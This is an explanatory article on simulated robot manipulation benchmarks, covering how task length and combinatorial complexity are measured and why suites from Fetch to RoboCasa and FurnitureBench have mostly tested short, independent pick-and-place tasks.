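# Simulated Robot Manipulation Benchmarks: Why They Have Been Short and Simple, and What Broader Ones Would Need

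## What do "horizon" and "combinatorial complexity" mean for a robot task?

A simulated robot manipulation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in a physics simulator. Researchers use it to compare programs that make a robot move objects. The robot is usually an arm with a two-finger gripper, though some benchmarks use dexterous hands or walking robots. Simulation costs less than using real hardware, and it lets a laboratory run thousands of attempts without breaking anything and give every competitor the same starting scenes. Most of the tasks are short. The robot picks up an object and puts it somewhere, and perhaps does so once more.

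Clearing a kitchen takes many steps, and some depend on others. For example, the robot must open the cupboard before it can put the plates inside. People often conflate these two properties. The *horizon* of a task is its length. *Combinatorial complexity* is how many distinct goals and action orders a family of tasks allows, and how much success depends on choosing the right order or arrangement. Either can grow without the other, so a good score on long tasks may be a poor predictor of performance on tasks with interdependent steps.

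### The parts of a benchmark

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tests a robot on building structures out of cubes. The physics simulator, MuJoCo, computes how bodies move, touch and fall. The robot is a UR5e arm with a two-finger gripper. At each control step, the simulator outputs an observation, which can contain the position and velocity of every joint and cube, camera images, or a written description of the scene. The program under test returns an action. In *BuilderBench*, a low-level action consists of five numbers, of which three shift the gripper, one turns it, and one changes the grip. A program that turns observations into actions is called a *policy*, and is usually a trained network. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting scene to success, failure or the time limit.

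A task's difficulty depends heavily on what the robot can observe. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest in simulated homes, restricts policies to colour and depth images and the robot's readings of its own body. Its *Evaluation and Rules* bars object positions and anything else that only the simulator could supply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such restrictions in *Embodied First Exam* by running the same 391 tasks twice, once with full access to the simulator's state and unlimited restarts, and once with only sensor readings and, for most tasks, no restarts. The strongest system they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 77% of the tasks in the first case and 30% in the second.

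Starting scenes have to vary, or a policy could replay one memorised movement. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the test versions of a task differ in the objects' initial state and the robot's starting position, and the organisers hold some versions back for the final ranking. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of 145 tasks with one to ten object placements each, randomises the layout of each scene. A scripted program first completes the task in every layout, so a policy's later failure cannot be due to an object placed out of reach.

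Benchmarks score tasks with *success predicates*, which are checks the simulator runs on its own state, such as whether the carrot is on the plate or the drawer is shut. *BuilderBench* uses a list of target coordinates, which may cover only some of the cubes in the scene. The *task success rate* is the share of episodes in which every goal condition holds, and *partial progress* is the share of conditions that hold. A policy that always places nine objects out of ten would score 90% on partial progress and zero on task success, so readers need to know which score a headline figure uses. *LADDER* reports both, while the BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by an average that includes partial credit.

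The time limit and how it is counted affect a task's difficulty. The BEHAVIOR Challenge allows one and a half times the mean length of the human demonstrations of a task, down from twice the mean in 2025. *LADDER* pauses the simulation while a system computes, so slow deliberation carries no penalty. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulation running and counts a fixed eight seconds for every reply from the model that controls the robot, so a ball rolling across the table keeps moving during that time.

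### The systems that take these tests

*Reinforcement learning from scratch* starts with no examples and no pretrained model. The program tries actions, receives a reward when something goes right, and adjusts. Ghugare and colleagues report that one standard algorithm learns to stack two blocks in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. In those experiments, the gripper floated freely without an arm, which made the simulation faster.

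A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It learns mainly from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of successful attempts at a task. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied 20,000 demonstrations, 200 for each of 100 household tasks. People recorded all of them by steering the simulated robot remotely.

*Task and motion planning* is older and involves no imitation. A search procedure chooses both the order of actions and the collision-free movements that carry them out. It needs a symbolic statement of the goal and an estimate of where objects are. One planner in *LADDER*'s comparison, TiPToP, gets its goal conditions from a language model, then executes the whole plan without checking during execution whether it is working.

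General-purpose models, which also write software and answer questions, now control robots. Wang and colleagues let such a model choose whether to issue actions directly, write a program that issues them, or train a policy and run it. Bai and colleagues compare the first two methods closely. When the model issues actions directly through tool calls, each reply triggers at most one action per arm, and the model must reply again to continue. If it writes a program instead, one reply can contain loops and conditions, and the program can take a new camera reading and branch on it without another reply. A model may also act as an *orchestrator*, which splits an instruction into subgoals and sends each one to a policy or a set of movement tools.

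### Four measures of horizon

Researchers measure a task's length in control steps, in seconds of robot time, in the time a person would need, or in *subgoals*, intermediate results such as one object placed where it belongs. They often call a task "long-horizon" without saying which measure they mean, and the measures do not convert into one another.

*LADDER* reports the median time a trained policy took to complete one placement, for each of two arms with separate policies. A monitor with access to the simulator's state gave each policy one placement at a time.

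| One object placement | WidowX arm | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | 1 | 1 |
| Control steps | 27 | 250 |
| Seconds of robot time | 5.4 | 16.7 |
| Seconds for a person (rough estimate) | 0.5–1.8 | 1.7–5.6 |

The step counts differ by a factor of nine and the seconds by a factor of three. Much of the gap in steps arises because the WidowX receives five commands a second and the Franka fifteen. The bottom row estimates how long a person would take, by dividing the robot's seconds by 3 to 10. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed real robots and found them typically that many times slower than people. A person's time should not depend on which robot arm is used, so the two ranges ought to agree. They overlap only at a little under two seconds, which seems about right for moving a carrot onto a plate.

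Across tasks, too, more steps do not always mean more subgoals. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) lists the approximate minimum number of steps for the longest task of each type in the benchmark. Rearranging up to four cubes takes about 400 steps, as does a task with drawers, windows and locks that calls for up to eight separate manipulations. Walking a simulated humanoid through a maze takes about 3,000 steps, but the paper lists no subtasks for it.

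A control step is also different from a decision, since one decision can cover many steps. In *Foresight* (2026), putting three cubes into a bowl took 1,646 simulation steps on average in successful episodes. The policy issued 16 steps at a time, so the network ran about 103 times for three subgoals. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a model controlling the BEHAVIOR robot at 30 commands a second could send up to 150 commands, or five seconds of movement, in one call. The interface alone can change the number of decisions. On Bai and colleagues' tasks, which scripted programs finish in 38 seconds on average, Claude Code needed a median of 37 replies when it could only nudge the arm by fixed amounts, and 19 when it could call ready-made skills such as picking and placing. At eight seconds a reply, the wait is about five minutes with fixed nudges and two and a half minutes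 with ready-made skills.

Human completion time has the advantage of not depending on the machine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses it for software. For each model, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model has a given chance, such as 50%, of completing. In robotics, human completion time can mean two things, because a person can do a chore by hand or by steering a robot. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, puts the contest's demonstrations at 211 million frames and about 1,950 hours across 20,000 episodes, an average of about 10,550 steps or 5.9 minutes each. These times are for people controlling a robot remotely. A person doing the chores by hand would presumably be faster, by a factor that varies with the chore.

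Subgoals are closest to the intuitive idea of "more to do", but their number depends on how a subgoal is defined. Wang and colleagues count three stages when a robot puts a tomato into a closed fridge: opening the door, getting the tomato in, and shutting the door. *LADDER* defines a subgoal as one pick-and-place action, so the same task has only one. The winning entry of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), split even the task of turning on a radio into a chain of stages, with the robot picking up the radio near the start and putting it back at stage nine. Subgoal counts are therefore much better for comparing tasks within a benchmark than between benchmarks.

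### How many goals, and in what order

The first part of combinatorial complexity is the number of possible goals. In a simple example with *n* labelled blocks, each block stands either on the table or on exactly one other block, and at most one block can sit directly on top of any other. The number of possible goals is then the number of different sets of towers the blocks can form.

Suppose there are *k* towers. Line up all *n* blocks in a row, which can happen in n! ways. Cut the row into *k* pieces by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps between neighbours, and read each piece as a tower from bottom to top. Since it makes no difference which tower comes first, this procedure produces every arrangement k! times over, and dividing by k! corrects for that. Adding up over all possible numbers of towers gives:

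Sum over k from 1 to n of (n!/k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1)

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the cuts. Three blocks have 6 arrangements with one tower, 6 with two and 1 with three, for a total of 13. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, and ten have 58,941,091. *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the same values.

The formula undercounts the arrangements possible on a real table because it ignores where the towers stand, how each block is turned, and any structure in which a block rests on two others. It also counts only goals, whereas a task pairs a starting arrangement with a goal. Ten blocks allow about 3.5 × 10^15 such pairs, and no dataset of demonstrations like the BEHAVIOR Challenge's 20,000 could cover them one by one. A policy that handles ten blocks in general must therefore cope with *held-out combinations*,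 which are test tasks made of familiar parts in an arrangement absent from its training.

The second part is *order dependence*, the property that one step makes a later step possible or impossible. Some of Park and colleagues' tasks require the robot to unlock a drawer, open it, put a cube inside and close it. Only one of the 24 possible orders of these four steps works. Wang and colleagues record such constraints as a task graph, whose nodes are stages and whose connections show the order in which the stages must be reached. The share of possible orders that satisfy the graph roughly measures order dependence. This share is one in 24 for the drawer and one in six for the tomato and the fridge.

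An instruction can also impose an order that isn't physically necessary. *LADDER* has tasks of the form "first put the banana in the bin, then the orange". The reverse order would be just as feasible, but it would be scored as wrong. Such a task tests whether the system follows instructions, not whether it can work out for itself that the drawer must be open before the cube goes in.

Horizon and combinatorial complexity are independent. Putting ten unrelated objects into a roomy bin has ten subgoals and 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which succeed. The task is long and gives the robot ten chances to drop something, but the robot doesn't have to work out an order. Ghugare and colleagues similarly remark that stacking ten blocks should not count as significantly harder than stacking two for a system that already has a pick-and-place planner. A tower does have to be built in order, but the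 order is obvious because each block goes on top of the last.

A large number of goals does not make a task hard either. In one of Park and colleagues' puzzles, a robot arm plays Lights Out on a grid of up to 24 buttons, where each press flips the colour of the button and its neighbours. The largest grid has 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible states. But the order of the presses does not matter. The result depends only on which buttons are pressed an odd number of times, and elementary algebra can identify them. This is easy for a program given the rules, but harder for a network that must infer them from recordings of random presses.

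Planning researchers came to the same conclusion about blocks decades ago. Any arrangement of ten blocks can be turned into any other in at most 18 moves by taking every tower apart and then building the new ones from the bottom up. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast on every large case, but finding some plan is trivial. *Blocks World*, by Slaney and Thiébaux, lists their 1995 report subtitled "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second" and a program that finds optimal plans for up to about 150 blocks. The number of arrangements of 150 blocks has more than 250 digits, but the problem stays manageable because a simple rule always gives a safe next move.

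Tasks become difficult again when no such rule is available. One structure in *BuilderBench* has three blocks and falls down unless the robot builds it in one particular way. Building it takes only a few moves, fewer than many tasks that researchers call long-horizon. It is not among the 13 arrangements of three blocks, because the formula covers only straight towers.

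## What have the standard robot-arm benchmarks tested?

The most widely used robot-arm benchmarks rarely include structures that collapse unless the robot builds them in one particular way. Between 2018 and 2026, these benchmarks went from one box on a bare table to thousands of objects in furnished kitchens, but in most tasks the robot still moves only one or two things. Researchers still use many of the older suites, mainly to compare learning algorithms quickly.

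### Single skills and one kitchen, 2018 to 2021

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) found no standard environments for training one policy to reach many different goals, so it introduced its own, built around a model of a real arm, the Fetch. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released a revised version with four tasks. The robot moves its gripper to a point, pushes a box across a table, hits a puck so that it slides to a spot beyond the arm's reach, or picks up a box and takes it to a target that may be in the air. Each scene has at most one object. The target changes from episode to episode, and the policy receives exact positions from the simulator. An attempt succeeds if the gripper or object, depending on the task, ends up within 5 centimetres of the target.

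An episode lasts 50 control steps at 25 steps a second, or two seconds. The policy receives no credit for coming close, which makes learning slow. Hindsight experience replay, the title technique of the 2017 paper, addresses this by treating a failed attempt as a successful attempt to move the object to wherever it ended up. With it, an algorithm that otherwise struggled learned from 4.75 million steps, about 53 hours of simulated robot time. Reaching a point was so easy that even partly broken programs sometimes learned it, as Plappert and colleagues admit. *LaGEA* (2025) still uses all four tasks with the same 50-step limit. Because the scene contains only one object, the robot never has to clear others out of the way or move objects in a particular order.

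Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2019) built a simulated kitchen for longer tasks in *Relay Policy Learning*. The kitchen, now known as Franka Kitchen, has a Franka arm, a microwave, a kettle, four burner knobs, a light switch, two hinged cabinets and a sliding one. Each goal involves four of these elements. For example, the robot has to open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on the light and slide open a cabinet within 280 control steps. The score is how many of the four elements end up where they should be.

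For training data, people recorded 400 sequences in virtual reality, moving four elements one after another in each. A policy that only imitated these sequences completed an average of 2.4 of the four elements and finished all four in 21.7% of attempts. Practicing each goal by trial and error and then merging the results into a single network produced a policy that could reach almost all the goals.

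Franka Kitchen has more subgoals than most later suites but little combinatorial complexity. There are 210 ways to choose four of its ten elements, and Gupta and colleagues used 17 of those combinations, all present in the demonstrations. The kitchen stays the same, and the elements are independent, so the kettle can be moved whether or not the microwave is open.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) used the kitchen to test offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot practise. It sorted the recordings into three datasets. In "complete", the robot always performs the desired subtasks in order, so imitation is enough. In "partial", some recordings show the whole task, and the rest contain subtasks that may be unrelated to it. In "mixed", no recording shows the whole task, so the program has to join pieces of different recordings,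 which Fu and colleagues call stitching. The mixed dataset is therefore an early test of held-out combinations, though with only four subtasks to combine.

D4RL is still widely used. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) calls it the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, and *AdamO* (2026) lists Franka Kitchen among four standard tests. Younis and colleagues regenerated the datasets because the originals depended on unmaintained software. The new data differ slightly, so old and new scores are not strictly comparable. Younis and colleagues also reverse the original descriptions of the "partial" and "mixed" datasets, while *Policy Agnostic RL* (2024) follows the original ones.

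*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) was built for breadth, with 100 hand-designed tasks for a Franka arm on a table. They range from reaching a target to building a pyramid from six blocks, or opening an oven and putting a tray inside. The policy receives camera images and is rewarded only when the whole task is complete, so opening the oven but leaving the tray on the table earns no reward.

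Each task has one or more variations, which usually differ in the target object or its colour. Within a variation, the objects start each episode in new positions. Demonstrations take almost no extra work to produce, because the designer of a task marks a series of waypoints for the gripper and a motion planner connects them for any starting layout.

Many researchers use only 18 of the 100 tasks. *RVT* (2023) lists this subset, which has 249 variations. Seven tasks account for 210 of the variations, which differ mostly in colour (which jar to close) or number (how many blocks to stack or buttons to press). The oven and pyramid tasks are not in the subset. *HDFlow* (2026) nevertheless uses it to test long-horizon planning, training on 100 successful demonstrations of each task. By 2025, the best policies trained on that many demonstrations had an average success rate above 80%.

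General-purpose models do worse on such tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models on 182 manipulation cases from established suites, including RLBench. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 47.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 44.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.8%. Huang and colleagues ran each case once, so the order of the top three could easily change in a repeat.

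Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built *Meta-World* to test whether one network can learn many skills, and whether those skills help it learn new ones. The suite has 50 tasks for a Sawyer arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or pushing a puck. In each task, the robot handles either one object whose goal position varies or two objects with a fixed goal. The policy reads all positions directly from the simulator and receives a reward that rises as the gripper approaches the object, grasps it and moves it towards the goal.

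Researchers can train and test a policy on the same 10 or 50 tasks. In a harder version, the policy trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to learn five new ones with a little practice. *METTA* (2026) still uses the harder version.

Each Meta-World task is easy by itself, but getting one network to learn them all at once is hard. The suite comes with a simple hand-written program for every task. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) found that these programs succeed more than 90% of the time on all 50 tasks when an episode lasts 200 steps, and on 42 tasks when it lasts 150.

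Published Meta-World scores may not be comparable. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that the suite's reward functions had changed without documentation and that papers had compared results from before and after the change. On the ten-task version, the published scores were 85.4% for a method called PaCo and 71.8% for an older method, soft modularization. When McLean and colleagues ran both with the newer rewards, PaCo scored 73.6% and soft modularization 84.9%. On all 50 tasks, soft modularization reached 65.8%. The researchers also suggest that future benchmarks could combine skills, for instance by having the robot pick up one object and then push another.

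Two simulation toolkits also date from this period. The first, robosuite (2020), has nine standard tasks, including lifting a block, opening a door, wiping a table and passing a hammer from one arm to another. In its full pick-and-place task, the robot sorts four groceries into four bins, but most papers use a version with just a can. Robosuite has been influential mainly as the software that LIBERO and RoboCasa run on.

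ManiSkill (2021) began with doors, drawers, chairs and buckets, and focuses on handling unfamiliar shapes. For example, a policy might practise on some cabinets and then have to open others. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ManiSkill in a comparison as having 2,600 object models for 20 tasks, or 130 per task. The current version, ManiSkill3, runs many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor, which makes it suitable for reinforcement learning from scratch.

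### Instructions, kitchens and copies of real laboratories

In CALVIN (2021), a Franka arm follows English instructions at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three coloured blocks. There are 34 tasks, such as opening the drawer or pushing the blue block to the left. The training data are about 24 hours of recordings in which people steered the arm without a set task. In the standard test, the policy receives five instructions in a row, each only after the simulator confirms that the robot completed the previous one. The score is the average number of instructions completed before the first failure. By 2025, the best policies averaged more than four out of five, even at a desk whose layout and colours were new to them.

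Unlike five separate tasks, a chain of five instructions tests whether the policy can start each instruction with the arm and the blocks wherever the last one left them, which may be an awkward position. However, the policy never has to remember a plan or decide what to do next. *Policy Agnostic RL* uses an existing variant of CALVIN in which the robot has to open the drawer, switch on both lights and move the slider in a single episode. This variant resembles Franka Kitchen, and its four parts likewise don't depend on each other.

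LIBERO (2023) has become the usual first test for vision-language-action models. It has 130 tasks for a Franka arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Three groups of ten tasks each vary one thing: where the objects are, which object the robot has to pick up, or what it has to do with the objects. A fourth group of ten, LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. A policy normally trains on demonstrations of the same tasks it is tested on, so little is new in the test apart from the exact starting positions. By 2025, the best models averaged above 95% across the four groups, and researchers have since built altered versions to check whether models still score as well after small changes.

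RoboCasa (2024) put the robot in full-sized kitchens. Of its 100 tasks, 25 are single skills, such as opening a cabinet or turning on a tap, and 75 are composites of several skills, many of them based on suggestions from a language model. The training data combine human demonstrations with a larger number of automatically adapted copies of them. Its 2026 successor, RoboCasa365, has 365 tasks, most of them composite, in 2,500 kitchens. These two suites are the most serious attempt to go beyond one or two steps, but many papers that use RoboCasa report results only for the single skills.

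RoboTwin 2.0 (2025) has 50 tasks for two arms, such as handing over a block or lifting a pot together. The simulator varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instruction, and a program generates the demonstrations. Coordinating two arms adds difficulty because one arm can block the other, but few of the tasks involve more than about three objects.

For all of these suites, researchers usually train and test policies in the same simulator. SimplerEnv (2024) instead reproduces real laboratory set-ups in simulation, so that researchers can test policies trained on real robots without using the robots. Its tasks are short, such as putting a spoon on a towel or a carrot on a plate. Zhu and colleagues count eight tasks, while *LADDER* counts four, probably because it includes only those for the WidowX arm.

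Two newer suites extend this approach. RobotArena-∞ (2025) has 74 tasks in scenes reconstructed from recordings of real robots, and RoboLab (2026) has 120 tasks in photorealistic scenes. *LADDER* used SimplerEnv, RobotArena-∞ and RoboLab to build tasks that each require placing one object. Policies trained on real robots succeeded at these tasks 85% of the time.

### How many steps the tasks have

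The table compares the simulated suites. The means and maximums in the third column come from *LADDER*, which counts only object placements. The column's other entries follow from the task descriptions and include actions such as opening a door.

| Suite | Tasks | Subgoals per task | What varies | Usual training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 4 | 1 | Object and target positions | Trial and error |
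| Franka Kitchen | 17 goals | 4 | Which four elements to move | 400 human recordings |
| RLBench | 100, often only 18 | 1 to at least 6 | Object, colour, position | Planner-made demonstrations |
| Meta-World | 50 | Usually 1 | Object and goal positions | Trial and error with graded rewards |
| robosuite | 9 | 1 to 4 | Object positions | Trial and error or human demonstrations |
| ManiSkill | 20 | Usually 1 | Object shapes and positions | Generated demonstrations or trial and error |
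| CALVIN | 34 | Mean 1.0, maximum 1 | Desk layout and colours, block positions | About 24 hours of undirected human recordings |
| LIBERO | 130 | LIBERO-Long: mean 1.6, maximum 2 | Layout, object, goal | 50 human demonstrations per task |
| SimplerEnv | 4 or 8 | Mean 1.0, maximum 1 | Object positions, appearance | Demonstrations on real robots |
| RoboCasa | 100 | 1 to several | Kitchens, objects | Human demonstrations and adapted copies |
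| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 | 1 to about 3 | Objects, clutter, lighting, table height, wording | Generated demonstrations |
| RobotArena-∞ | 74 | Mean 1.0, maximum 2 | Scenes, objects | Demonstrations on real robots |
| RoboLab | 120 | Mean 1.9, maximum 11 | Objects, clutter, wording | Demonstrations on real robots |

Counting placements makes some tasks look shorter than they are. LIBERO-Long's ten tasks have a mean of 1.6 placements and a maximum of two, so six tasks have two placements and four have one. In one of those four, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it, but turning on the stove does not count. By the same rule, the standard four-part goal in Franka Kitchen would have a single subgoal, because only the kettle goes to a new place.

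CALVIN scores 1 for a different reason. *LADDER* counts each of its five chained instructions as a separate task because the policy receives them separately. Someone interested mainly in how errors build up over time could reasonably count the whole chain as one task with five subgoals, but *LADDER*'s count is better for judging whether a policy can carry out a long instruction.

Only 4 of RoboLab's 120 tasks have six or more placements, so its maximum of 11 overstates how long its tasks usually are. Its longer tasks also differ from the shorter ones in clutter and phrasing, so a lower score on them could have several causes. *LADDER*'s comparison leaves out RoboCasa, whose composite tasks would probably have raised the numbers. Still, LIBERO-Long and SimplerEnv don't test long tasks under any reasonable way of counting. Even if every action counted as a step, most LIBERO-Long tasks would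 have two or three steps.

### More objects, similar tasks

The number of objects has grown much faster than the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues list 30 object models in 5 categories for CALVIN, 75 models in 51 categories for LIBERO, 731 in 147 for RoboTwin and 2,509 in 153 for RoboCasa. RoboCasa has more than 80 times as many models as CALVIN, which appeared less than three years earlier. Over a longer period, the mean number of placements rose only from 1.0 in CALVIN to 1.9 in RoboLab.

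These two kinds of variety test different abilities. New objects, kitchens and lighting test whether a policy can recognise and grasp unfamiliar things, which any useful robot must do, but not whether it can work out what to do first. A designer can combine 100 objects and 20 containers into 2,000 instructions like "put the carrot in the bowl", but they all have the same structure. By contrast, success in a task with only three plain blocks can depend on the order of the moves.

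*Beyond Short-Horizon* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most simulated benchmarks still concentrate on short or simple tasks such as picking and placing, even after the advances in RoboCasa and RoboTwin. This slightly understates RoboCasa's composite tasks, but it is a good description of what researchers usually run.

Some simulated benchmarks go well beyond one or two independent placements, including RuleSafe, the chores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, and the locked drawers in OGBench. In RuleSafe, a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands has to open safes that follow 20 different locking rules. On one safe, the knob must turn before the handle will, and the handle must turn before the door opens. Others need a password or a certain total number of turns. The robot's cameras do not show how far it has got, so a policy that looks only at the current image can confuse one stage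 with another.

### Assembly on real robots

Some of the most demanding arm benchmarks don't rely on simulation. In FurnitureBench, a real Franka arm assembles small 3D-printed versions of IKEA furniture. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *FurnitureBench*, designed eight pieces, with three to six parts each:

- a lamp, a stool and a chair
- a square table, a round table and a desk
- a drawer unit and a cabinet

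Assembly takes 7 to 17 phases, which are subgoals such as grasping a leg, inserting it or screwing it in. A person steering the robot needs roughly 60 to 230 seconds, or 600 to 2,300 control steps. The longest assemblies take more than 40 times as many steps as a Fetch episode.

The parts constrain one another in ways that a carrot and a plate do not. A screw has to line up with its hole before the robot can turn it in. The wrist can rotate only so far, so the robot has to let go of a leg and grasp it again several times to screw it in. Attached legs get in the way of the next one. Since the robot has only one arm, it pushes parts against a fixed obstacle on the table to hold them still.

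The parts' starting positions vary at three levels of randomness, and the score is the number of completed phases. Heo and colleagues provide 5,100 demonstrations, about 220 hours. Almost half of these cover a much simpler task, attaching a single table leg. In 2023, the best imitation or offline reinforcement learning method they tried completed an average of 2 out of 12 subtasks in the full assemblies.

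That result is mostly evidence about dexterity. In separate tests of single skills, inserting and screwing were especially difficult. A robot that fails after two subtasks rarely gets far enough for a bad choice of order to matter, so the score is weak evidence of whether the methods could have planned the whole assembly.

Real-robot results are also difficult to reproduce. Heo and colleagues had ten people each build the set-up from the instructions, which took about three hours. On these copies, the same trained policy completed an average of 84% as many phases as on the original equipment. The policy was sensitive to small changes in the background and the camera angle.

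The Functional Manipulation Benchmark puts more emphasis on the order of assembly. In *FMB*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a real Franka arm pick up printed pieces, turn them if necessary and insert them into matching holes with 1 to 2 millimetres to spare. Of the 66 pieces, 54 cover nine shapes in six sizes, and the robot inserts these one at a time. If a piece is lying in a position from which the robot cannot insert it directly, the robot has to rest it at an angle on a small stand and grasp it again.

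The other 12 pieces belong to three interlocking assemblies, whose pieces fit together only in specific orders. For these, the robot has to choose the right piece from several on the table and insert it next to those already in place. Luo and colleagues recorded about 22,500 demonstrations. They also provide trained policies for the separate stages, so a researcher interested only in the order of the steps can use those policies for grasping and insertion.

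Three assemblies, averaging four pieces each, cover few of the possible constraints. Four pieces have only 24 possible orders, and the demonstrations use the same three assemblies as the test, so a policy could memorise an order that works for each. The benchmark tests generalisation with five unfamiliar pieces that differ from the training pieces in shape, size and colour, but none of them requires the robot to work out a new order.

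## Why did these benchmarks stay short and simple?

The Functional Manipulation Benchmark has only three assemblies because its designers wanted it small. Luo and colleagues describe its tasks as "deliberately scoped to be narrow", so that researchers can track progress with datasets and models of manageable size. Few other designers explain their choice so openly, but many report practical limits. Most of these limits make long tasks difficult, but they explain less well why so few short tasks depend on the order of the steps.

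### Random behaviour almost never finishes a long task

A program trained by reinforcement learning from scratch starts by moving more or less at random. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, it learns nothing until it finishes by accident.

Suppose random movement completes a placement once in 1,000 tries, each placement takes one second, and placements succeed or fail independently. A task with one placement then yields its first reward after 1,000 attempts on average, or 17 minutes of simulated robot time. Two placements take a million attempts of two seconds each, or 23 days. Three take a billion attempts of three seconds each, or 95 years. If a placement succeeds with probability p, a task with k placements takes 1/p^k attempts on average.

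Running 4,000 copies of the scene at once would cut the 95 years to about nine days. But even then, adding a fourth placement would raise the wait to 32 years, so the extra computing would make only one more placement practical.

Experiments show the same pattern. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated Fetch arm to stack blocks. With hindsight experience replay alone, the arm never stacked two blocks, which takes a single pick-and-place, because random movements almost never grasp a block. With 100 human demonstrations, it stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts. With four blocks and a reward only at the end, success fell to 1%. It rose to 54% when some practice attempts began partway through a demonstration.

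Even placing a single object can be too hard for a standard algorithm to learn. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, and a standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. The paper's method, Go-Explore, solved the task by saving simulator states it had reached and exploring onward from them.

A designer can instead reward each placement separately. In the example above, a program that has learned the first placement then needs only about 1,000 more attempts to discover the second, so the attempts needed for each placement are added rather than multiplied. But such rewards can lead a robot to stop before finishing the task. In one of Nair and colleagues' tests, the robot placed one more block and then stopped, because continuing risked knocking over blocks that already earned reward.

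Ghugare and colleagues tested algorithms on tasks with up to four cubes, using a very fast simulator and rewards that rise smoothly as the cubes approach their targets. None of the algorithms ever succeeded on the more complex tasks. The researchers blame poor exploration and the amount of practice the algorithms need.

The obstacle is therefore well documented, but the claim that designers kept their tasks short because of it is mostly an inference. Heo and colleagues come close to stating it. They write that learning furniture assembly from scratch might take millions of real-world interactions, and that they recorded demonstrations to make the benchmark more feasible.

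### Demonstrations multiply with the combinations

Demonstrations solve the exploration problem, but people have to record them. The 20,000 demonstrations of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge total about 1,950 hours, or 19.5 hours per task. One person working 40 hours a week would need 49 weeks to record them, even if no attempt failed. Long tasks produce many failures. Nair and colleagues threw away more than half of their recordings of six-block towers because the operator had knocked the tower over while letting go of a block.

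The number of possible tasks grows even faster than task length. With ten objects and five containers, for example, a task could be to put some of the objects into particular containers. The table assumes 200 demonstrations per task, as in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, and ten seconds per placement.

| Placements per task | Different tasks | Hours of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 28 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 1,250 |
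| 3 | 15,000 | 25,000 |

Three placements would already require about 13 times as much recording as the whole BEHAVIOR dataset, even though the table counts different orders of the same placements as one.

*LADDER* calls it infeasible to collect demonstrations for every combination of subgoals. A policy that could recombine familiar skills would not need them, and *LADDER* tests for this ability using policies trained on single placements. But designers who supply training data for each task, as LIBERO's and FurnitureBench's did, must produce more data for every task they add, which discourages variety as well as length.

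It also encourages designers to test policies on the tasks they trained on. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge used the same 50 tasks for training and testing. The winning team therefore replaced the network's written instructions with one learned code per task, as described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*.

### Contacts, crowded tables and checkable goals

At every step, a simulator must find where bodies touch and compute the forces between them. Each contact force has three components, and forces on the same body affect one another. A block that touches the table at its four corners gives 12 unknowns, and a tower of ten blocks gives 120. The matrix that links the unknowns grows from 144 entries to 14,400, although many are zero because most pairs of blocks don't touch. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes contact as the remaining bottleneck, even in simulators that run on graphics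 processors.

Detailed shapes are also hard to simulate quickly. Beker, Geist and Martius (2026) explain in *Lodos* that fast simulation often depends on approximating objects with spheres, capsules, cylinders and boxes. This works well enough for putting a carrot on a plate, but not for tasks that depend on the shape of a screw thread.

Simulators also struggle to keep contacts stable. According to Beker and colleagues, most simulators used in robotics make friction forces slightly too weak, so every contact eventually slips under a constant force such as gravity. Contacts can instead be modeled as damped springs, but this requires either very small time steps at difficult moments, which slows all the parallel scenes to the pace of the slowest one, or careful hand-tuning for every new scene.

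These researchers build simulators, so we can only infer that slow or unstable contact influenced which tasks benchmark designers chose. The most direct evidence is that Ghugare and colleagues left the arm out of their reinforcement learning experiments to gain speed.

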